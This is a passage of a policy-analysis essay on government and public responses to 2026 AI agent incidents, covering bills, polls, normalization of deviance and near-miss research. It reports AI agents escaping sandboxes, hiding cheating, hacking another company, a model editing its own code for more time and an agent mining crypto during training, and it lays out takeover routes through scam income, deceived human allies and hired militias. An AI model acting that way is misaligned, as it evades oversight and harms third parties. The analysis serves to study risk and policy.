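On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the first relevant bill, the FRONTIER Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have required outside audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. A national framework takes longer than two days to draft, so the bill must have been mostly written before what Kingdon would call the policy window opened.

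Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy wanted an AI kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals.

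A coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate on September 16 to ask for safety standards set by the government instead of by companies. In the letter, which the advocacy group ARI (2026) posted, the coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits and for Congress to leave stronger state laws in place.

Two weeks later Hawley chaired a Senate hearing called "Rogue AI". Altman declined an invitation to testify. Chris Painter of METR described how OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their cheating, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators, "These are our warning shots." Hawley favoured making companies pay for what their agents break. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought existing negligence and product-liability law might already allow this in some cases, but expected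 years of confusing judgments. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, for agents that cause physical injury, death, or damage to critical infrastructure. This rule would not have covered Hugging Face, and neither did the state reporting laws.

The senators also argued about the race with China. Joni Ernst said that if America paused, China wouldn't. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that tightly restricts its own internet would let rogue agents loose in its economy. If Gallego is right, the two countries have more reason to cooperate than they do in David Tan's model of the race, since each would want to hold back dangerous systems out of self-interest. But Gallego based his argument on China's censorship, and a government can control what its citizens read while still racing to build AI.

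Hugging Face had to defend itself against the attack with an openly available Chinese model, because American companies' models kept refusing to analyse the malicious code. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models with no restrictions. Robert Trager of Oxford University instead expected governments to restrict open models, and thought governments that did so would owe people protection against cyberattacks. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports both views.

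By December 4, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
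| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Liability for unintended actions against third parties, and limits on the speed of development |

The SAFE AI Act is the broadest of these. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which would close the gap that troubles European lawyers. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and set how much human oversight its research must keep. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Like the American drug law of 1938, the act would regulate a whole process instead of one particular harm.

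The original FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones. None of the December bills would override stronger state laws, which is a big shift in five months. But Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, and Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three bills. All three will also have to be reintroduced, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills it hasn't passed expire then. Democrats take control of the new Congress, which may help, but the president has said that AI companies should police themselves.

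### The polls and their missing baselines

Most Americans tell pollsters they want stricter rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, has the most useful wording.

| What Quinnipiac asked American adults | Result |
|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned, 25% not |
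| Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 53% more harm, 34% more good |
| Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous agents doing so? | 52% people, 33% agents |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| What should American AI companies do about the pace of development? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

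It's unclear how much the summer's intrusions affected these numbers. The pollsters gave an earlier comparison only for the question about harm and good, and that result had changed little since March 30, well before OpenAI's admission. But what happened at Hugging Face affected hardly anyone's daily life, so people could have become much more worried about catastrophe without changing their answer to that question. Without a March figure for the question about human survival, nobody can tell whether 73% was a jump.

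The question comparing people with agents gives the optimists less support. Two months after the best-documented case of misaligned agents, Americans were still more worried about human misuse, by 52% to 33%. They could be right, since criminals using AI do far more damage today than agents acting alone. But if an early harm is supposed to teach the public that AI systems may have aims of their own, this one doesn't seem to have made that the leading concern. The forced choice does hide some of the worry about agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September 18 poll, found that most Americans worry about models acting on their own to harm people. Most also wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

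Voters can be concerned about AI without making it a priority. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September survey of 1,502 registered voters in which half thought AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues they said they cared about. The low ranking is more credible because the survey was for a new organisation that Bores had launched, which would hardly have hoped for that result. A politician therefore doesn't risk much by ignoring an 86% majority on AI.

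### How much the intrusion caused

American policy had begun to change before July, weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security officials and financial regulators because it was so good at finding software flaws. In early June, Trump ordered federal agencies to prepare for AI-powered attacks and invited companies to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release. Later that week the government temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and a related model, and it also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol. Kahn and Forlini describe these steps as a marked shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

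In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The same month, on the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The two September polls followed both the intrusion and Coxon's resignation, so they can't isolate the effect of either. The coalition that wrote to the Senate cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers in the same sentence.

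The intrusions prompted some of these responses more clearly than others. OpenAI's pause, its 30-minute rule and the lawsuit almost certainly wouldn't have happened if the agents had stayed in their sandboxes. The accord's clause on unintended hacking closely follows the companies' disclosures, though the administration had been working with the companies for months and might have wanted some accord anyway. The EU had set the August date for its enforcement powers long before the intrusions, but they gave the AI Office its first cases. The original FRONTIER Act was coming regardless. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

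The December bills are the hardest to attribute to any one event, because their sponsors could point to Mythos, the intrusions and the whistleblowers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Kahn and Forlini in July that the Hugging Face attack might not bring regulation on its own, but that it was one of several wake-up moments for American regulators. This fits the research on focusing events, in which accumulated experience often did more than a single shock. It also makes the optimists' claim difficult to test. If several events each contributed a little, the record can't show how much any one of them mattered, or that misalignment mattered more than fear of foreign hackers.

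It is too early to call the response a failure. The law prompted by the 1937 elixir deaths passed about eight months after them, and eight months from OpenAI's admission is late March 2027.

### Eighteen months and five doublings

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI models' time horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the horizon kept doubling at that rate, it would grow 32-fold in 18 months, to as much as 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

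The same sum works for other delays.

| Delay | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's admission to early December 2026 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 2.4 times |
| Elixir deaths to the 1938 drug law | 8 | 2.2 | 4.7 times |
| SAFE AI Act, from passage to most measures | 18 | 5 | 32 times |
| SAFE AI Act, from December 2026, if it passes in June 2027 | 24 | 6.7 | about 100 times |
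| Colonial Pipeline attack to November 2026, with no reporting rule in force | 66 | 18.3 | about 330,000 times |

The last row casts doubt on the method, because it implies single tasks that would take a person more than 4,000 working years, a length that has little meaning. The result also depends heavily on the growth rate. METR estimated in early 2025 that the horizon was doubling every seven months, which would mean roughly sixfold growth over 18 months instead of 32-fold. A model with 32 times the horizon is also not 32 times as dangerous. The horizon measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, and a system that fails half its long projects might not be able to sustain a conspiracy for long.

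If a misaligned system needs physical capability to be catastrophic, the factor of 32 greatly overstates the problem, because software tasks are a poor guide to how well robots handle unfamiliar objects. Google DeepMind's Jie Tan expects useful robots in daily life in five to ten years, so an 18-month wait would use up 15% to 30% of that time. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, its measures would start at the end of 2028, three to eight years before Tan expects those robots. The optimists' fourth claim, that rules will arrive before physically capable systems do, would then look fairly safe. It would look much less safe if general-purpose models learned to run robots well, because physical capability would then start to advance at the same pace as digital capability.

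If digital capability is enough, the factor of 32 understates the problem, because it measures growth from today's level as though that level were harmless. In July, hundreds of agents could already coordinate and take over another company's servers. The delay we can tolerate depends on how many more doublings a system needs before it can do something irreversible. An 18-month delay is tolerable if the system needs more than five, but if it needs only two, the law has to take effect in about seven months. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the intrusion, expects agents to be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027, less than two months after the new Congress meets. Some of those doublings may already have happened, because companies' unreleased models are ahead of the public ones METR tests.

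The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency orders to halt a model. But the government evaluators meant to find dangerous models would probably come with the later measures. Until then, the secretary would depend heavily on companies to report problems, and the state laws might not require them to report another escape like July's.

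## How repeated harm becomes normal

New rules for AI will take months or years, and there will presumably be more incidents in the meantime. Optimists expect each incident to add to the pressure on governments, while pessimists expect normalization. That term covers at least four processes, which have different remedies.

| Process | What changes | Whose judgement changes | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
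| Habituation | A familiar level of harm stops attracting notice | Anyone who lives with the harm | Compare today with a fixed date in the past |
| Normalization of deviance | The official standard of acceptable risk slips | The people running the technology | Outsiders who hold to the original standard |
| Reading near misses as successes | A lucky escape makes the danger feel smaller | Anyone who learns how it turned out | Describe how close the disaster came |
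| The Lemoine effect | A kind of warning loses its credibility | The audience for warnings | Judge each warning by what the technology can now do |

### Slow growth

Habituation is the simplest way repeated harm becomes normal. People react less to a harm as it becomes familiar, and they tend to compare its current level with last month's instead of the level a few years ago.

Recorded AI incidents have grown in a way that makes them easy to get used to. Stanford's AI Index, which takes its figures from the AI Incident Database, counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That is about 55% growth a year, or less than 4% a month. If the growth were smooth, someone who takes notice only when a month is at least 25% worse than the one before would never notice it, even though the number of incidents would double about every 19 months. The same person would notice if a whole year's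 growth came in a single month.

The database relies heavily on news reports, so its figures partly measure what journalists find interesting. If editors lost interest in deepfake scams, recorded incidents could fall even as the scams increased. The rise in recorded incidents up to 2025 suggests that journalists, at least, had not lost interest by then.

Counts of software vulnerabilities are even harder to interpret. The main public catalogue added about 29,000 flaws in 2023, 40,000 in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025, but some of this growth came from better record-keeping. Linux's maintainers, for example, began assigning catalogue numbers to flaws in Linux themselves in 2024 and have added thousands. A recorded flaw is also not an attack, and finding one may prevent an attack if somebody fixes it in time. The counts show that security staff have to get used to a lot of warnings, but they are weak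 evidence of how much harm the public has come to accept as normal.

Armed machines have also spread in small steps. Drones dropped tear gas on people in 2018 and again in 2024, and each time this caused outrage in the region but no lasting response. Someone who had seen only toy drones before seeing robots assault a trench would probably have been shocked.

### Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book about the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

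Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would never damage them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of the rings. Engineers investigated, found that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights had worse damage, they did much the same and accepted that too, and by 1985 they expected some erosion.

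The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the disaster, gave an example of this reasoning. On one flight, gas eroded a ring to a third of the depth that made rings fail in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't designed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. They couldn't prove that the cold would make the rings fail, and their managers overruled them.

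Vaughan's main finding was that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. They documented the damage and held the required reviews, but each review used the previous flight as its standard. Normalization of deviance differs from habituation because NASA's engineers were paying close attention to the O-rings. More publicity or data would not necessarily have helped them.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. The employee who told Booth that incidents related to the July 2026 intrusion had been "happening for a while" also said that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the hole. But the employee thought it was impossible to patch everything a creative AI might try.

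Patching holes becomes normalization only if people start to treat an escape that would once have stopped a test as ordinary maintenance. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test of June 2026 continue, but they may not have understood what they had found, and one decision can't show that OpenAI had lowered its standards. Showing that would require evidence of earlier alerts of the same kind that OpenAI had treated more seriously.

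### Lucky escapes

The best experimental evidence for any of the four processes concerns near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Some read that the manager's decisions led to success, some that they led to failure, and some that only luck prevented a failure. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed.

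In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive it on a day when a severe storm was likely. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on how often storms caused the wheels to fail. One group also read about near misses, in which the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged.

Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported the results in a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article. There was a 95% chance of a storm, and a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving meant about a 38% chance of losing the rover. Three quarters of the near-miss group drove on, compared with 13% of the other group.

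Both groups put the risk of failure at 40%, but the near-miss group was more comfortable with it. Its members didn't seem to have inferred that storms were less dangerous than the data suggested. A rover's surviving several storms could be a reason to think so, but a weak one, since even at a 40% risk a rover would survive three in a row about 22% of the time. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and conclude that near misses mainly reduce the felt risk.

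Better risk estimates may not be enough to persuade officials. An official could accept that the next escape has a 10% chance of causing serious harm and still feel safe because the last five caused none.

Near misses also affect choices about hazards at home. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people who knew of earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. Outside the laboratory, researchers surveyed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida in 2019 as Hurricane Dorian approached. The storm missed, and when they resurveyed 255 of the households, people were less worried about flooding. But people had good reason to worry less once no hurricane was on its way, which weakens the result as evidence about near misses.

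A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) varied that interpretation. People who saw the event as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

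In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls reassuring near misses "resilient" and alarming ones "vulnerable". A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city can be either, depending on whether people think about the undamaged city or the last-minute change in the wind. Vulnerable near misses do little more than restore ordinary caution, leaving people about as likely to take precautions as those who have heard of no near miss.

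People could accurately describe the Hugging Face intrusion in both ways. The resilient version would emphasise that the company locked out the agents within days and found no tampering with its public models. The vulnerable version would emphasise that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had already stopped for reasons nobody has explained. The experiments suggest that officials who hear only the resilient version could end up more relaxed than officials who hear nothing about the intrusion.

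### Alarms that come too early

In the Lemoine effect, people judge early incidents correctly but misjudge later ones, when the systems are stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares use AI consciousness as their main example in If Anyone Builds It. In fiction, a machine that says it has feelings has crossed a bright red line. Real chatbots trained to imitate people said such things when there was little reason to believe them. The companies responded by training or instructing their models not to make confident claims about consciousness, which did not settle whether the claims were true. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the line actually crossed as "dull reddish-brown", and expect people to keep ignoring it as it gradually turns redder.

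If Anyone Builds It argues that people have also grown used to AI deception and escape attempts. Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. Since then, models have lied to researchers, and one from Sakana AI tried to change its own code to give itself more time for a task. The book describes the reaction as roughly "a collective shrug". These early cases were easy to dismiss because they happened rarely, in contrived laboratory tests, and the models may only have been role-playing.

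Judging each new alarm by the whole past record is a reasonable habit that could cause the problem. Suppose ten alarms in a row have been false. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate from a short record, gives the chance that the next is real as (0 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 8%. Then the technology improves until half of all alarms are real. After ten more alarms, five of them real, someone who lumps all twenty together will still put the chance at only 6 ÷ 22, or about 27%. Their estimate is rising, but too slowly. Someone who checked how capable the system was at each alarm would catch up much sooner.

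Research on natural disasters gives mixed support. The Center for Advanced Hindsight's *The Psychology of Riding it Out* cites work by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter to argue that people who get regular warnings become used to false alarms. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, Simmons and Sutter found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

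Dillon describes contrary evidence from a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave again when Hurricane Fran approached later that season.

These results are compatible if people forgive one false alarm but not dozens. AI would then be closer to the tornado case, since people have heard warnings about it for years. But tornado warnings always come in the same form from the same office, while AI warnings come from many people and describe different events. Someone who has stopped listening to predictions of conscious chatbots might still listen to a warning from a company that has just lost control of its AI agents.

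Katja Grace (2021), a researcher who studies the future of AI, disagrees with Yudkowsky about how groups come to recognise danger. Grace thinks people usually escape dangers because evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few brave people speak up early. The premature alarm that Yudkowsky and Soares blame for later complacency would then be a normal part of recognising danger. In the smoky-room experiments, too, somebody had to stand up first. Early alarms could well discredit the topic for some people while making it easier for others to raise.

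### Four incidents before July

AI incidents drew very little response in the nine months before OpenAI's admission. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that four of them should have been warnings.

| Incident | What the AI did | Who made it public | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage by GTG-1002, a Chinese state group (reported November 2025) | 80–90% of the work | Anthropic, in a dedicated report | Front-page news, then one congressional hearing |
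| Hack of nine Mexican agencies (December 2025 to February 2026) | About 75% of the work | Lesser-known security companies | Very little |
| Sandbox escape by Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Broke out and posted on public web pages without instruction | Anthropic, in a 244-page document | Very little to the escape itself |
| JadePuffer, an extortion group (discovered July 1, 2026) | Apparently everything | Sysdig, then specialist news sites | Very little |

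The amount of damage doesn't explain which incidents people noticed. In Mexico, the attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including records on taxpayers and victims of domestic violence, and took administrative control of the infrastructure behind the state of Jalisco's computer systems. The tax and election authorities were among the organizations breached. At Hugging Face, the agents copied four private code repositories.

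The four incidents are not all examples of normalization, because people can't get used to something they have never heard of. JadePuffer reached few readers outside the security profession. The details of the Mexican hack came from companies most people don't know, and Anthropic never gave it a dedicated alert like the one it gave GTG-1002. Most people probably ignored these two incidents because they didn't know about them.

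GTG-1002, by contrast, was front-page news. Less than a month later the urgency had gone, and the hearing on it also covered quantum and cloud computing. Habituation to AI-run espionage can hardly explain this, since GTG-1002 was the first widely reported case. People could also relax because human operators still guided Claude and few members of the public felt any effect. The later incidents should have weakened both reasons, because JadePuffer apparently needed no human guidance and the Mexican hack exposed the records of much of the country's population.

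The Mythos case shows that a model can get a lot of official attention while its escape gets hardly any. Mythos alarmed officials that spring, but they had less reason to discuss the escape because Anthropic mentioned it deep in a long technical document. They were worried about what criminals or foreign states could do with the model, and an escape that no criminal had caused didn't fit that concern very well.

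The lack of publicity may itself result from habituation among journalists, though, if editors had already decided that another AI-assisted hack wasn't news. The rising number of recorded incidents is some evidence against this, but the count ends in 2025, before three of the four incidents became public.

### Why July was different

The Hugging Face intrusion still drew official attention. On August 3, leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its data on what they called an "unprecedented and alarming" event.

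A response after four failures counts against the strongest form of the pessimists' argument. If every incident has the same one-in-ten chance of bringing a response, as in one case from the earlier arithmetic, the probability of four failures followed by a success is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 6.6%. If the chance starts at one in ten and halves after each failure, as in another case, the probability is about 0.5%. The record is therefore about 13 times as likely if the chance is constant.

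That ratio makes the optimists' case look somewhat stronger than it is. It counts the five incidents as equally alarming, and the earlier arithmetic was about serious rules, while the only clear results from July so far are attention, voluntary measures and draft bills. But the ratio does show that people could still react after months of neglect.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that presentation made much of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic had the authority to make people listen, and they said that their incidents mattered. A study of NASA's safety climate, co-written by Madsen, gives some support to the idea that an event counts as a warning partly because somebody in charge says it does. According to ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA’s tragedies*, the study found that people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety relative to goals such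 as efficiency, and when they stressed the importance of the project.

GTG-1002 is the main counterexample to this explanation. Anthropic had plenty of authority in November 2025 and devoted a whole report to the case, but concern still faded within weeks. A warning may need an authoritative source to spread widely, but that evidently isn't enough.

A source's admission could matter more than its prestige. In November, Anthropic reported that foreign spies had abused its product, whereas in July OpenAI reported that its own agents had attacked another company without orders. A company has little reason to invent a confession like that, which leaves no foreign enemy to blame. Hugging Face couldn't say whose model was responsible when it first disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The letters came only after OpenAI said the model was its own, although the damage hadn't changed.

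There are other plausible explanations. A footnote in *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that OpenAI's model found and used a previously unknown software flaw, which made the incident more serious than Anthropic's. It was also a much better story, with machines escaping from a laboratory to steal the answers to a test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* emphasises that researchers had caught most earlier misbehaviour in controlled tests, while this time there was a real victim. (Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

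Even so, the same column describes readers who dismissed the event at once. Some called it a marketing stunt. Others said that software has no intentions, or that the models were only repeating hacker stories from their training data. People could have raised the last two objections after any AI incident of the past decade, regardless of what the AI had done. This roughly fits the Lemoine effect, though a few hostile replies on a social network can't show how common the effect is.

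Attention also led to more disclosure. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records and disclose similar cases, and Meta followed on August 6. Normalization makes each new incident less noticeable, but here one incident led other companies to find and publish incidents that outsiders would not otherwise have known about.

### Telling boredom from ignorance

If people ignored the Mexican hack because they hadn't heard of it, more reports would help, but they could worsen habituation if people are already tired of AI incidents.

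A survey experiment could help separate the two. Researchers could randomly assign half of a large sample to read about GTG-1002, Mexico, Mythos and JadePuffer, then describe a new AI incident to everyone and ask how worried they are and which policies they support. If habituation is the problem, the half that read about the earlier cases should be less worried by the new incident. If that half is more worried, evidence accumulates as Grace expects, and the earlier neglect was more likely due to a lack of publicity. Random assignment matters because people who follow AI news closely probably differ from everyone else in how worried they were to begin with.

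A single session can't reproduce months of headlines, so news coverage would be a good second test. Researchers could compare coverage of incidents from late 2025 and late 2026 that were similarly severe and that companies announced in similar ways. If habituation explains the change, the later incidents should get less coverage, and it should fade sooner. If publicity explains it, coverage should depend mainly on who announced the incident and how prominently, regardless of the date. The comparison would have to exclude the weeks just after July 21, when almost any escaped agent got coverage.

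Neither test would detect normalization of deviance, because the people whose standards slip work at the companies and already know about the incidents. To detect it, outside auditors would need old alerts as well as new ones. They could pick pairs of similar alerts from a year apart, hide the dates, and ask engineers from outside the company to rate how serious each one was. If the engineers rated the alerts as equally serious but the company had stopped its tests only for the older ones, its standard would have slipped.

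## How money and influence could buy physical capability

The public may stop noticing AI-run fraud, but pessimists think the proceeds could still pay for the human labor and machines that AI systems lack, perhaps years before robots are good enough to be dangerous by themselves.

### From income to control

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) gave this argument its best-known form. Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, assumed enormous numbers of AI systems with roughly human skills, not superintelligence. He wrote that if such systems were about as numerous as people and wanted to disempower humanity, "we've got a civilization-level problem". He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

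Karnofsky thought AI systems without bodies could recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. The AIs could show these allies how to make a lot of money, and the allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so an AI's headquarters would look to the authorities like someone's business.

The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes would take a slower route, gaining money and trust by being useful. In 2024, researchers at METR considered a cruder route, in which escaped copies of a model use money from scams to pay for computing power and run more copies. The researchers saw no decisive barrier to the number of copies growing large.

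All of these accounts need the same four steps:

1. Get income or followers.
2. Keep them when banks, police or the AI's developer try to take them away.
3. Spend them on labour, machines or protection.
4. Control what they have bought, even after the people involved find out whom they are working for.

How hard it is to turn money and influence into physical capability depends on the buyer. A criminal gang or a government that uses AI already has people, accounts and often weapons, so the AI only has to raise its user's income. This misuse could end in catastrophe even if no AI system is misaligned.

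A misaligned system acting for itself starts with none of those things, and has to hide from its developer as well as the police. A company growing on AI revenue can acquire physical capability most easily, because it can legally keep its money, order thousands of machines and advertise for staff. In this argument, the company becomes dangerous only if its AI systems take control of its assets from its managers.

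### North Korea's thefts

People have already turned digital crime into physical power on a large scale. Around October 29, 2026, hackers took roughly $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Within days the FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The sum equals 22% of the country's 2025 gross domestic product (Lee, 2026, *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*). TRM Labs, a tracing company, counts $12.8 billion stolen by North Korea since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026 (*North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*).

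Government totals are more cautious and less recent. Eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team after Russia vetoed the renewal of a United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The team's report, *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), counts at least $2.8 billion in thefts between January 2024 and September 2025, including only those the team could confidently attribute to North Korea. In 2024, cryptocurrency theft brought in about a third of North Korea's foreign currency. Its IT workers, many of whom take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, probably earned another $350 million to $800 million.

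North Korea also kept and spent the money. By September 2025 it had cashed out everything it stole from the exchange Bybit that February, about $1.5 billion. The monitoring team found that North Korean officials used stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar) in deals for military equipment and for copper, which goes into munitions. In 2025 one procurement agent planned to buy an armoured vehicle this way for nearly $1 million. In the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, published by the UK government, the eleven governments say the stolen billions are for North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, and the US Treasury says much the same.

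Nobody can trace a particular stolen coin to a particular missile, though, and North Korea has other income. Lee gives an estimate of $22 billion since 2022 from its support for Russia's war in Ukraine. More importantly, North Korea carried out all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 and turned to cryptocurrency theft only around 2017, when it already had weapons scientists, factories and an army that obeyed orders. Its thefts are therefore strong evidence that digital crime can finance weapons for somebody who already runs a state, but much weaker evidence that a newcomer with only money could build an armed force.

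So far, AI has assisted human hackers, who remain in charge. The monitoring team reports that the hackers use chatbots to write more convincing messages to their targets and to help with code. The FBI has also blamed North Korea for a separate scheme involving deepfake videos, which brought in $400 million over 18 months (The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026)), enough to buy a lot of equipment.

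### Scam compounds and the militias that guard them

For a newcomer, Southeast Asia's scam syndicates are a better comparison than North Korea, which had an army before it had the money. The syndicates began with money and acquired buildings, workers and armed protection as they grew.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that scam victims across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025, according to NDTV. The estimate for 2023 was $18 billion to $38 billion, according to Tabla. Some of the increase may come from wider coverage, since the 2023 figure originally covered only East and Southeast Asia. Neither range includes American victims, who reported losing $10 billion in 2024 to operations based in the region (UN News, 2026).

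In April 2025, UNODC estimated that hundreds of industrial-scale scam centres together made just under $40 billion a year in profit, which is a different measure from victims' losses (Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*). According to the same UNODC research, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, many groups reinvested their profits and grew to an industrial scale, with a workforce of hundreds of thousands, some complicit and many trafficked.

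*UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) describes how criminal groups in the region now share financial and operational infrastructure across several illegal markets. A newcomer would therefore no longer have to build its own. Delphine Schantz, UNODC's regional representative, compares the arrangement to "corporate franchising", with specialised departments for laundering, trafficking and data. An AI system with money could in principle become another customer. It would not need to persuade anyone to join a conspiracy, because the suppliers are used to clients who don't explain themselves.

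Money can also buy protection from an existing armed group, so the buyer doesn't have to raise its own. In May 2025 the United States sanctioned the Karen National Army, a militia in eastern Myanmar, accusing it of leasing land to scam operators and providing security at their compounds.

Paying the militias did not make them loyal. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity and fuel to several border areas where compounds operated, and China pressed for a crackdown. Militias that had been profiting from the compounds then handed over thousands of the people inside them. In northern Myanmar the Ming family had gone further and controlled its own militia. The family lost its territory to rival armed groups within a few months, starting in late 2023, and a Chinese court later sentenced eleven of its members to death. Both cases suggest that hired force is least dependable under government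 pressure, which is when an AI system would need it most.

### What AI systems have earned and hired so far

AI systems have made a start on getting income and followers. They have hardly begun on the later steps.

The most famous rich AI is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, launched the account in June 2024. The next month the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October a stranger created a joke cryptocurrency, GOAT, based on one of the chatbot's themes, and sent the chatbot some. Truth Terminal promoted the coin to its followers, and within weeks the total supply was nominally worth more than $1 billion and the chatbot's share was worth millions.

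Truth Terminal got its income mainly by being entertaining, and nobody had to be deceived about what it was. But Ayrey held the wallet and reviewed the posts, so any purchase would have had to go through a person. GOAT has since lost more than 90% of its peak value. Selling millions of dollars' worth at once would have driven the price down, so the peak figures overstate what Truth Terminal could have spent.

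A research team at Alibaba described an AI agent called ROME that mined cryptocurrency during its training, in a technical report first posted in December 2025. Alibaba's cloud firewall raised security alerts about the training servers, and the team found that the agent had diverted some of their computing power to mining. Nobody had asked it to do this, and its task didn't require it. The team judged the behavior to be a side effect of training by reward. They didn't report how much the mining earned.

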